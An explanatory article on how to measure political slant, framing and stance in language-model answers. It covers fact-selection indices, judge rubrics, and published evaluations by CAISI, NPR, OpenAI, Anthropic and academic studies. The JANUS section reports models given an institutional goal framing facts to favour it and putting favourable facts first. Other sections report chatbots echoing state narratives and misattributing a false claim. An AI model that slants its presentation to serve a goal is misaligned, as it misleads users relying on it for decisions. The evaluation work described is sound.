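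The slant ratings are less dependable than the accuracy labels. GPT-5.5 agreed with human annotators on the accuracy of 94% of 880 sentences, whereas GPT-5.2 agreed with them on ideological slant in 80% of cases, in a sample of only 25 articles and their 75 summaries. If GPT-5.2 wrongly rated a neutral article as slanted and then rated its summary correctly, the pair would count as a reduction in slant. Such errors probably exaggerate how much the browsers neutralise the news. They can't easily explain the gap between Edge and Chrome, because both browsers summarised the same articles.

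Both scores are narrower than their names suggest. The accuracy score measures fidelity to the article, so a faithful summary of a false story would score 100%. The slant rating covers only framing, tone and evaluative language, so a summary that left out one side's facts and reported the other's in flat prose might well count as neutral.

### Recording which facts an answer uses

To detect that kind of omission, an evaluator needs a list of what the answer could have included. The method has five steps:

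1. Collect verified facts that bear on the question, and ask people from each side what is missing.
2. Label each fact with the side it favours, before seeing any answers.
3. Put the question to the model many times, in several wordings.
4. Match the claims in each answer to the facts in the pool. Fact-check any claim that isn't in the pool and report it separately.
5. Calculate the share of each side's facts that the answer used, and subtract one share from the other.

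The resulting selection index runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning equal coverage. Suppose the pool for the bridge question contains 12 true facts, six that favour closing the bridge to cars and six that favour keeping it open. One answer uses five facts for closing and one against, and another uses three of each.

| Answer | Facts for closing | Facts against closing | Accuracy | Selection index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
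| A | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 100% | (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67 |
| B | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 100% | (3 − 3) / 6 = 0 |

A fact-checker would rate these answers equally, although most readers would come away from A more inclined to close the bridge.

Because the index compares shares, it can also handle evidence that favours one side. If the pool held nine facts for closing and three against, an answer that used all 12 would score 0. An answer that gave three of each would look balanced but score 3/9 − 3/3 = −0.67, because it would leave out six of the nine facts for closing. This works only if the pool reflects the actual evidence. Someone who adds many trivial points for one side can make a fair answer look slanted, so researchers should publish the pool with the scores.

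Another weakness is that the index counts all facts equally. Suppose one fact against closing is that ambulances would take six minutes longer to reach the hospital, and raters consider it five times as important as any other fact in the original pool. The facts against closing now have a total weight of 10, and those in favour still have 6. If answer A's single fact against closing is the one about ambulances, its index falls to 5/6 − 5/10 = 0.33. If answer B omits that fact, its index rises to 3/6 − 3/10 = 0.20. Most of the difference between the answers has disappeared. Raters should assign the weights before they see any answers, and a result that depends heavily on one disputed weight is weak evidence.

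Even with good weights, one answer is weak evidence of slant. If a model with no lean picked six of the 12 facts at random, it would produce a split of five to one or worse about 8% of the time, and an uneven split more than half the time. Language models don't pick facts at random, but their answers do vary. *BiAxisBias* (2026) had models make a two-way choice about statements. The choice changed at least once across three calls with an identical prompt in 6.3% of cases, and across three equivalent wordings of the question in 10.5%. An average of 0.67 over many answers and wordings would be good evidence of selection slant, but answer A alone would not.

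*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) uses the same formula to test models working for an institution. Each of its 160 invented scenarios gives a model six facts to summarise for someone facing a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Three of the facts favour the institution's aim and three count against it. Each model wrote one summary under a neutral system prompt and another under a prompt that assigned it a role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The difference between the two summaries measures the effect of the goal. The neutral summary is closer to a default.

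The goals hardly affected which facts the models included. Under the neutral prompt, the summaries contained 99.3% of the favourable facts and 99.6% of the adverse ones. With a goal, they contained 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones. This offers limited reassurance, because a model summarising only six facts hardly has to leave any out. A pool of 12 facts and a tight word limit would force it to omit some. An open question, which the model must answer from memory, would be even closer to ordinary use.

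### Stating the same facts in different terms

When two texts contain the same facts, any difference in slant must come from their wording, order or emphasis. An evaluator can therefore give a model the same set of facts under two conditions, keep only the pairs in which both answers include every fact, and compare how the two answers present each one.

Giannouris and colleagues had a judge model compare each sentence with the fact behind it and mark the presentation as favouring the institution's goal (+1), neutral (0) or working against it (−1). For example, writing "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900 keeps the number but makes it seem small. Assigning a goal raised this framing score by an average of 0.20, and the increase was statistically significant for all 12 model configurations. It also changed the order of facts. In pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact, the favourable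 one came first about 11 percentage points more often. This change remained significant for 11 of the 12 configurations among only the pairs of summaries that contained all six facts, which a checklist of included facts would have passed.

The effects were strongest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance, and near zero for most models in legal scenarios. A test on one subject is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves on others.

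Matched texts can also test the scoring method. An evaluator can write the same facts by hand in each side's preferred terms and submit both versions for scoring. The accuracy scores should be identical and the slant scores should differ. If the accuracy scores also differ, the judge is counting a point of view as a factual error.

Few politically charged terms are exact equivalents. "Invasion" and "special military operation" refer to the same Russian action in Ukraine, but "invasion" means that troops entered another country by force, which they did. Replacing "invasion" with "events in Ukraine" might lower a slant score by removing that fact. Evaluators should check that two versions support the same factual conclusions before treating them as matched.

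### When one score covers both

Some prominent evaluations combine truth and point of view in a single number. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The test used 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

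A ratio of four doesn't show how often a model repeats the narratives. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates for DeepSeek V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The difference is substantial, particularly in Chinese, but on these figures V3.1 did not repeat most of the narratives in either language.

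CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using a "CCP alignment score", which is the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and was minimally affected in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and narratives since its DeepSeek report, and warns that the scores in the two reports are not directly comparable. Kimi's 26% is therefore not evidence that Chinese models had become more partisan than DeepSeek V3.1, which scored 12%.

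The score combines at least three kinds of answer. A model might falsely deny that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. It might give a true but selective account, praising the fall in Chinese poverty without mentioning the famine under Mao. Or it might call Taiwan an inalienable part of China, a political position that fact-checking can't settle. These answers have different causes and call for different remedies, but each could raise the same percentage.

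CAISI also presents the score as a measure of censorship, although a model that refused every question would presumably align with no talking points and score close to zero. This matters because Chinese models often refuse. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, summarises a 2026 study in PNAS Nexus that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0% to 3%. When the Chinese models answered, the researchers distinguished between disputing the question's premise, leaving out key information and inventing facts. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) similarly labels each response separately for refusal, integrity of information and state-aligned framing, so readers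 can see when a model stops refusing and starts giving answers that adopt the state's framing.

CAISI tested for Chinese government narratives on behalf of the US government, under a White House plan that directs it to evaluate Chinese models. The fourfold gap could still be accurate, and American prejudice would not easily explain the difference between Kimi's Chinese and English answers. But the test has no matching list of misleading American narratives, so it can't show whether the American models are less partisan in general or only less aligned with Beijing. CAISI's more recent report on DeepSeek V4 Pro and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) don't settle this, because neither includes a narrative score.

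Combined scores can also make accuracy look worse than it is. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers must therefore have failed without containing a factual error. For instance, the 90% could include both an accurate answer that relied on partisan sources and an answer that gave an invented polling date.

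NPR avoided this by scoring only falsehoods. It worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, to write two questions about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. One question asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed it had. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six chatbots in July 2026. NPR checked whether each answer was correct from the start, whether it analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled.

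On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Some answers rated as muddled contained a correct warning but placed it late in the response. When asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that many "failed" responses contained useful context and that such questions are rare in normal use.

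NPR's result is easier to interpret than CAISI's because each narrative had a fact-check behind it, but it shows little about point of view. An answer could correctly reject a Russian falsehood, then describe the rest of the war entirely in Kyiv's terms, or in Moscow's, and still count as a debunk. In addition, all 15 narratives were false, so a chatbot that rejected anything from Russian, Chinese or Iranian sources would have done very well. Adding true claims from those governments and false claims from their opponents would show whether a chatbot's verdicts depended on the evidence or on which side made the claim.

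## Scoring which side an answer takes

Stance detection means labelling which side a text takes on a stated issue. Researchers developed much of it using social media posts. In 2016 the organisers of SemEval, a recurring competition in language processing, asked teams to label each tweet as for or against a given target, or neither. Targets included Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. Naming the target matters because you can't determine a text's stance from its tone alone. A cheerful tweet about one candidate may count as against her rival, even if it never mentions him.

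A tweet usually has room for one opinion, so three labels are enough. A chatbot's answer may run to several hundred words and present both sides' arguments before leaning towards one side in the last paragraph. Evaluators of long answers therefore have a judge model read the whole text and place it on a graded scale.

### From answers to a number

The procedure starts with an issue and its two poles. If the issue is whether a region should let hunters shoot wolves, pole A is allowing the hunt and pole B is banning it. Both poles should be positions that people hold. Chalkidis criticises IssueBench for including "climate change is good", which has no meaningful group of supporters. Most models would presumably reject that statement whatever their lean on climate policy.

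The evaluator then writes a rubric, which defines each score for the judge. The wording in the middle column is close to Chalkidis's, and the last column applies it to the wolf example.

| Score | Rubric | An answer about the wolf hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exclusively (100%) on the side of pole A | Argues only for the hunt |
| 2 | Substantially (75%) on the side of pole A | Mentions objections but mostly argues for the hunt |
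| 3 | Neutral or ambivalent | Gives both cases and favours neither |
| 4 | Substantially (75%) on the side of pole B | Mentions the hunters' case but mostly argues for a ban |
| 5 | Exclusively (100%) on the side of pole B | Argues only for a ban |

The percentages guide the judge's impression, and nobody counts sentences to check them. In the IssueBench rubric, Röttger and colleagues reserved scores 2 and 4 for answers that were "overwhelmingly (90%)" on one side. Chalkidis lowered the bar to 75% because a judge might otherwise give a 3 to an answer that was 80% on one side. The same answers can look more neutral under the IssueBench rubric than under his.

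The test must also let the model choose a midpoint. Convovo's forced-choice election test didn't offer one, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, according to Bot Mutiny.

Relying on one judge is risky because a judge has its own viewpoint. Chalkidis took the majority label from three judges, none of which came from a developer whose model he was testing. The judges agreed least about Russia and Ukraine, and the one from DeepSeek differed most from the other two. With five possible scores, three judges can give three different ones, so an evaluator needs a rule for that case before scoring starts, such as taking the middle score.

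Refusals get a label of their own. A refusal takes no side, but scoring it as a 3 would make an evasive model look balanced. Once the evaluator has set the refusals aside, the formula is short:

lean = mean score − 3

The lean runs from −2, if every answer is wholly on the side of pole A, to +2, if every answer is wholly on the side of pole B. Suppose ten answers about the wolves score 3, 3, 2, 2, 3, 1, 3, 3, 2 and 3. Their mean is 2.5, so the lean is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, towards allowing the hunt.

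Six of the ten answers were neutral, three substantially favoured the hunt and one argued only for it. Publishing these counts next to the mean prevents readers from wrongly concluding that the model always favours the hunters slightly.

Leaving out refusals can also distort the score. If the model had refused the four questions on which it took a side, the remaining six answers would average 3 and the lean would be 0. Only the 40% refusal rate would suggest that something was wrong. In Chalkidis's study, the models refused 5% of the templated prompts and 2% of the model-written ones, too few to change his averages much.

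### Leanings that cancel out

A lean of 0 can describe two different models. All ten of one model's answers score 3, while five of the other's score 1 and five score 5, so each of its users reads a one-sided case whose direction depends on chance. The average distance from 3 distinguishes them, because it is 0 for the first model and 2 for the second.

Averaging across issues makes the problem worse because the choice of which side to call pole A is arbitrary. On neutral writing requests that Chalkidis built from templates, GPT 5.4 mini's lean was −1.56 on climate change (towards urgent action) and +1.36 on the war in Ukraine (towards Ukraine). The two average −0.10, which looks neutral. If he had called the Ukrainian side pole A, the same answers would have averaged −1.46.

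His full results show the same thing. Across the 18 neutral settings with templates, the signed leans average about −0.07, but the average distance from neutral is 0.48. Chalkidis sensibly reports the distance. An evaluator who wants one political score across many issues must first decide which poles belong on the same side, for example by American party, and the score then depends on how that party happens to combine its positions.

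A majority vote can also hide how much a model's stance depends on the wording of the question. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested nine models on 24 disputed issues, using three wordings of each, and recorded the stance that most of the wordings produced. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models were recorded as siding with India, but seven of those eight had taken the opposite stance in at least one wording. The models are old now (GPT-5 was among the newest), but any evaluation that keeps only the majority label can hide this kind of inconsistency.

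### OpenAI's five axes

Large developers also run their own tests, but neither of the two best-known gives a score for which side a model leans toward. OpenAI's October 2025 test has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five versions each: charged liberal, mild liberal, neutral, mild conservative and charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version is a question about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one opens with the claim that the country "is being invaded".

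GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades each answer on five axes. The examples here are invented.

| Axis | What the grader penalises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint beyond disagreeing about facts | Putting the user's phrase "our way of life" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Mirroring and amplifying the user's political stance | "You're right to be furious about this hunt." |
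| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "I think the hunt is wrong." |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate view over others when the user hasn't asked for one side | Four arguments for the hunt and one against |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason | "I can't discuss hunting policy." |

The grader then combines the axes into the 0-to-1 score, where lower is better. The pre-GPT-5 models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, respectively. OpenAI found little bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones.

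Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and that its axes target particular behaviours. OpenAI could reply that the axes are its working definition, but most people who read that a model has 30% less political bias will think of left and right. The score has no direction, because liberal and conservative opinions both raise it. This stops opposite leanings from cancelling out, but readers can't tell from the score which side the model favours. The nearest thing to a direction in the published results is that charged liberal prompts made answers less objective than charged conservative prompts did.

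OpenAI also applied the grader to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. The total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and code, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If one response in a hundred touched on politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

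### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a test that compares a model's answers to two prompts. Each pair of prompts asks for help on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican views of healthcare. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays and funny stories.

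A judge model decides whether the two answers are even-handed, meaning similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The judge also records how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the tested model refuses.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
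| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%, which Anthropic first reported as 28% and later corrected. Llama 4 refused most often, 9% of the time, and Grok 4 almost never refused.

The Claude models were given the Claude.ai system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic says such prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5 may be more even-handed in ChatGPT than its 89% suggests. Gemini's 97% is more impressive because it had no such prompt.

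A perfect score on Paired Prompts would not show which side a model takes by default, because the test measures whether the model helps both sides equally well when each asks. A model could write equally good speeches for and against the wolf hunt and still favour the hunters whenever an undecided user asked what the region should do. It would score 100% for even-handedness but have a lean well below zero.

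Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers along with the other models', and it may have given higher scores to answers that resemble its own or that fit the particular idea of fairness Anthropic trains Claude towards. The results don't suggest crude favouritism, since Sonnet ranked two competitors above both Claude models. When Anthropic checked the grading with GPT-5, the two judges agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise.

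Agreement of 92% is weaker evidence than it looks when most pairs pass, because two judges who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Claude and GPT-5 disagreed on 8% of pairs, which is larger than the three-point spread among the top four models, so the order of those four means little. Anthropic reports a correlation of 0.86 between the two judges' overall scores, but with only six models, one outlier can strongly affect a correlation.

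The judges disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic explains in its appendix that this is partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which both answers were helpful but one had clearly better arguments and evidence. Claude's reading seems closer to what Anthropic set out to measure. Still, the check supports the high scores more firmly than it supports Llama's 66%.

OpenAI's test is open to the same objection. GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models whose scores improved. OpenAI reports checks against its own reference answers but mentions no grader from another company.

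### What the companies have reported since

Anthropic has continued to publish scores, reporting 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. It also said then that three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, were working with it on a broader review of how its models handle free expression and politics.

In September, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. A Claude model again graded the answers. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the prompts, down from 5.1%. If each pair simply passes or fails, failures fell from about 69 to about 23. The improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user.

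Anthropic's latest even-handedness score is 99%, for the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the Anthropic pages it retrieved gave no number of pairs, no grader and no margin of error for that run. The site then tested several models on its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, using a judge from outside Anthropic. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 passed between 34 and 36 of them.

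A test of that size can't confirm a score of 99%, because a model that failed 8% of the time would still pass all 36 pairs about once in 20 attempts. But the result suggests that Claude's high scores don't depend entirely on using a Claude judge. The site's repeat runs showed stronger signs of lopsided answers from GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, though they covered only one Claude pair.

Scores this close to 100% make it hard to distinguish between good models with this test. Anthropic also trains Claude for the quality the test measures, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

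OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would share further results over the coming months. The safety section of its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers disallowed content, teenage users, images and mental health, but not political bias, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 does better or worse than GPT-5 on the five axes.

### Three ways of asking about one post

All the tests so far use prompts that evaluators or models wrote or adapted. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues used politicians' own words instead in *Whose Side Are You On?* (November 2026). They collected 108,125 posts from X, removed reposts, greetings and anything with a link or a mention, and then used a small model to screen out uncontroversial posts. The resulting benchmark, WorldPOLL, has 4,600 posts from 23 countries, with 100 from the governing side and 100 from the opposition in each. The researchers translated all the posts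 into English so that language would not affect the comparison.

A model's stance on each post was measured in three ways. The model answered five multiple-choice questions, which asked whether it was aligned with the post's position, favoured it, was compatible with it, agreed with it or supported it. Each question allowed "neutral" and "not sure". The model also wrote a direct reply to the politician, and a comment to go above the post when quoting it. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, labelled both texts. Human checkers found its labels correct for 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments.

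To see whether the three methods agree, Osman and colleagues ran 2,000 cases through Gemma 3 12B, a small model. At least four of the five multiple-choice answers matched in 1,460 cases, and they compared the methods on these more consistent cases.

| Methods compared | Cases with the same stance |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice and reply | 59.8% |
| Multiple choice and quoted comment | 55.4% |
| Reply and quoted comment | 75.8% |
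| All three | 48.9% |

The paper's text attributes the 75.8% to multiple choice and quoted comments, but it has just given 55.4% for that pair, so the figure must belong to the two written formats. All three methods agreed in only 36% of the original 2,000 cases.

Some of the disagreement comes from the instructions. The multiple-choice questions let the model stay neutral, whereas the instructions for the reply cast it as a social media bot and require "a clear opinion". A model with no firm view could follow both sets of instructions and still look inconsistent. In the 30 disagreements that two annotators examined, the model often had not reversed its position. Of the 90 responses involved, 22 expressed only a weak or hedged stance, ten missed the post's main point and nine cited too little context. The judge had mislabelled only three.

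The researchers drop inconsistent cases before they compare parties, which makes the remaining stances more trustworthy but leaves far fewer of them. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported four of the 100 posts from Russia's governing party and consistently opposed 17. Of the Russian opposition's 100 posts, it consistently supported 42 and opposed two. The remaining 79 governing-party posts and 56 opposition posts produced neither consistent support nor consistent opposition.

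A model can also oppose a party's posts without opposing its politics. The positions Luna rejected include conspiracy theories and disinformation in the Russian posts and partisan accusations in the American ones. If one party posts more insults or falsehoods, a model that objects to insults and falsehoods will look partisan. Osman and colleagues warn against reading the results as support for a whole political group. Matching the two sides' posts by topic and tone would make the comparison fairer.

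Comparing both sides at least exposes models that agree with everybody. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never consistently opposed any group's posts in the five countries with published results. Someone who tested it only on one party's posts would have concluded that it supported that party.

### A neutral score with one side's claim inside

Suppose a user asks whether the region should allow the wolf hunt, and the model gives this invented answer:

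"Supporters say a hunt is the quickest way to bring the region's wolf problem under control. Opponents say fences and guard dogs would solve the problem without killing a protected animal. The choice depends on how people weigh speed against animal welfare."

A judge that followed the rubric would correctly give this answer a 3, because it gives each camp one sentence and recommends nothing. OpenAI's grader would register no personal opinion, no refusal and apparently equal coverage.

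But suppose the opponents' main argument is that the region has no wolf problem, because wolves kill very few of its sheep. The answer then presents the hunters' claim as common ground and even attributes it to the people who deny it, yet a thousand answers like it would have a lean of exactly 0.

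## Analysing how an answer frames events

The wolf answer took no side on the hunt, but it framed the dispute as a choice between ways to solve a wolf problem. Most researchers take their definition of a frame from Entman's *Framing* (1993). In that definition, a frame can include a problem, its cause, its remedy and a judgment of the people involved.

Entman's example is American news during the Cold War, which treated civil wars abroad as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended supporting the other side. Many frames do only some of these things. The frame in the wolf answer only defines the problem, but the remedies the answer lists all depend on that definition.

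Framing can change decisions. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% of participants chose a programme described as saving 200 people, but only 22% chose the same programme when it was described as letting 400 die. Entman warns, though, that a frame in a text may not influence its readers, because they bring their own beliefs to it. Researchers can code a chatbot's answers to find out how they frame an event, but they would need to study readers to find out whether the framing affects them.

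### One sentence at three levels

Suppose that farmers are camping outside a construction site to protest against a dam that will flood their land. Police begin to clear the camp, some of the farmers break through the fence around the site, and police shoot two of them dead. A chatbot summarises the day in this invented sentence:

"Clashes erupted at the dam on Tuesday after protesters stormed the site, and two people were killed."

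The answer would probably pass a fact-check. A coder can analyse it at three levels, and at each level a different wording would fit the same events.

| Level | What the coder records | A rewrite that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| General frame | Security: a crowd threatens a guarded site | "Two farmers died on Tuesday in a protest against a dam that will flood their land." |
| Cause and blame | The protesters' entry set off the violence | "Clashes erupted at the dam on Tuesday after police began clearing a protest camp, and two people were killed." |
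| Grammar | The protesters act ("stormed"), but nobody does the killing | "Clashes erupted at the dam on Tuesday after protesters entered the site, and police killed two people." |

The levels overlap. For example, naming the police as the killers changes both the grammar of the sentence and who looks responsible. Coding the levels separately is still worthwhile, because a model can treat both sides alike at one level but not at another.

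The usual list of general frames comes from *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015). For the corpus, students labelled thousands of American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage using 15 categories, including economics, morality, fairness, crime, security, health and cultural identity. The categories apply to almost any issue, so an evaluator can compare answers on different topics.

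These labels are too coarse to show whose side of a conflict an answer reflects. An article about Israelis' security and one about Palestinians' security would both be labelled "security". In *Beyond the Battlefield*, Kaur and Arora (2025) applied the labels to news about the war in Gaza from American, British and Middle Eastern outlets. Coverage in all three regions was largely about crime, law, security and regulation, but it differed substantially in who was presented as assailants and victims.

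To find such differences, a coder has to record who does what to whom. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (2025) extracted cause-and-effect pairs containing the word "attack" from news stories and compared who appeared on each side. CNN tended to present Hamas as the attacker, while Al Jazeera presented Israel as the attacker and Palestine as the attacked. Limiting the comparison to one word prevents differences in subject matter from being mistaken for differences in blame. The method wouldn't detect blame that depends on where a story starts, as in the dam example, where one version begins with the fence and another with the camp.

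The obvious grammatical feature to count is passive verbs that leave out the person responsible, such as "were killed". *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of research papers on AI in universities, used automated rules to find 800 passives, 780 of which named no agent. It describes such counts as imprecise and treats nominalisation as more important. Nominalisation turns an action into a noun, which can leave out who performed it. For example, "clashes erupted" leaves out who fought whom, but a search for passives would miss it because the verb is active.

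Leaving out who did something isn't always a sign of slant. If nobody yet knows who fired, "two people were killed" is the most accurate wording. The omission is evidence of framing if the model was told that the police fired, or if it regularly names the killers when protesters kill police but not when police kill protesters.

### Coding the answers

The evaluator begins with a codebook, which defines each label and gives examples. General frames allow comparisons between topics but can miss what is distinctive about one. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, studied American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic and built their own list of frames because existing lists didn't fit the coverage. For answers about a conflict, a sensible compromise is to use general frames for the first level and specific questions for the other two, such as "Which event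 does the answer present as the start of the violence?" and "Does it name who killed the victims?"

A borrowed codebook can have its own point of view. The Media Frames categories include one for international reputation and foreign policy, defined as those of the United States. Card and colleagues also told coders to mark articles about foreign countries as irrelevant. That was reasonable for a study of American policy debates, but an evaluator who used the list unchanged to look for an American default would be using categories that already assume an American point of view.

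The coders should work without knowing which model wrote an answer or what result the evaluator expects. Replacing the parties' names with "A" and "B" also helps where the context doesn't reveal who they are. Otherwise coders may find what Kunjar and colleagues call "coder frames", which reflect their own first impressions more than the text. But coders need enough background to understand the answers. In *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025), which applied the categories to Brazilian news, a Portuguese annotator missed context that her Brazilian colleague understood. The annotators discussed difficult cases after each of four rounds, which is a good way to find gaps in a codebook before the main coding starts.

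At least two people should code the same answers independently so that the evaluator can measure their agreement. The choice of measure matters a great deal for rare frames. Suppose two coders read 100 answers and each marks five as using a morality frame, but only one answer is on both lists. They agree about 92 answers, mostly because neither applied the label. Two common measures give very different results:

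- PABAK, which is twice the raw agreement minus one, is 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84.
- Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for how often coders would agree by chance given how rare the label is, is about 0.16.

PABAK and alpha both have a maximum of 1, but when a frame is rare, only alpha will be low if coders hardly ever agree on which answers use it. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), a collection of articles about the Russo-Ukrainian war, reports an average PABAK of 0.71 across nine frames, based on 85.7% raw agreement. That average is respectable, but alpha could be much lower for any frame that seldom appears.

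Even careful coders often disagree about framing. In *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (2023), agreement between coders (alpha) was 0.52 for yes-or-no questions about frames and 0.40 for whether an article gave anyone a particular narrative role. Card and colleagues got only 0.08 to 0.23 when they compared the exact passages annotators highlighted, partly because the codebook gave little guidance on where a passage should begin and end. Evaluators will get more consistent results if they ask coders about whole answers or sentences. Card and colleagues also regard some disagreement as informative, since readers can reasonably interpret the same text differently.

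Models can do some of this coding, but an evaluator should first check their labels against those of human coders. In the mpox study, human coders consistently did better than generative models. Kaur and Arora labelled general frames with Mistral 7B, a small model much weaker than current ones. When they tested it on the Media Frames Corpus, its average precision was 0.39 and its average recall was 0.58, so most of the labels it applied were wrong and it missed about two in five of the right ones.

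The final step is to calculate the share of answers that use a frame and compare it with a reference text. If 60 of 100 answers about the dam use the security frame, the share of 0.6 means little until the evaluator knows how often other accounts of the same events use that frame. The share also depends on the prompts. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, calculated such shares for hundreds of thousands of model-written headlines, but they had asked for headlines that supported or opposed a position, so the results don't show a default.

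Finding the errors in an answer about a conflict may require comparing it with a record of events, much as a summary is compared with the original article. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) compared models' labels for events in Nigeria and Cameroon with those in ACLED, a database of political violence. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, labelled up to 18% of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Adding a phrase that discredited one of the parties changed as many as two-thirds of some models' labels in Cameroon.

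### Framing in model-written news summaries

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measures how often models add framing when they summarise the news. It compares 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems, with summaries written by people. In one case, a human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model's summary described a "growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals", which is more dramatic and much less informative.

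Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert in framing analysis, who consulted a second expert about doubtful cases, also labelled 320 of the model-written summaries. The agreement between the models' verdicts and the expert labels was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the summaries that the models had called framed, the experts agreed about 77.8%. They also considered 16.3% of the supposedly unframed ones to be framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct the results:

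corrected rate = 0.778 × share called framed + 0.163 × share called unframed

If the models label half of a system's summaries as framed, its corrected rate is 0.389 + 0.082, or about 47%. The corrected rate can only range from 16.3%, when the models label none of the summaries as framed, to 77.8%, when they label all of them that way.

People's summaries had a corrected framing rate of about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Nearly all the more capable models, such as GPT-4, exceeded the human rate on political news, and many did so on health and science. Models trained on BBC summaries framed less than the versions without that training. This suggests a model can learn a plainer style, although small models also scored low because their summaries were often too poor to express a frame clearly.

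The correction makes the comparison with people look more reliable than it is, because the experts checked only model-written summaries and the models' votes may be wrong at a different rate for human-written ones. Length also complicates the comparison, since longer summaries have more room for framing. The paper reports that framed summaries averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, though both figures seem far too long for one-sentence summaries and may be character counts. The systems are also several years old.

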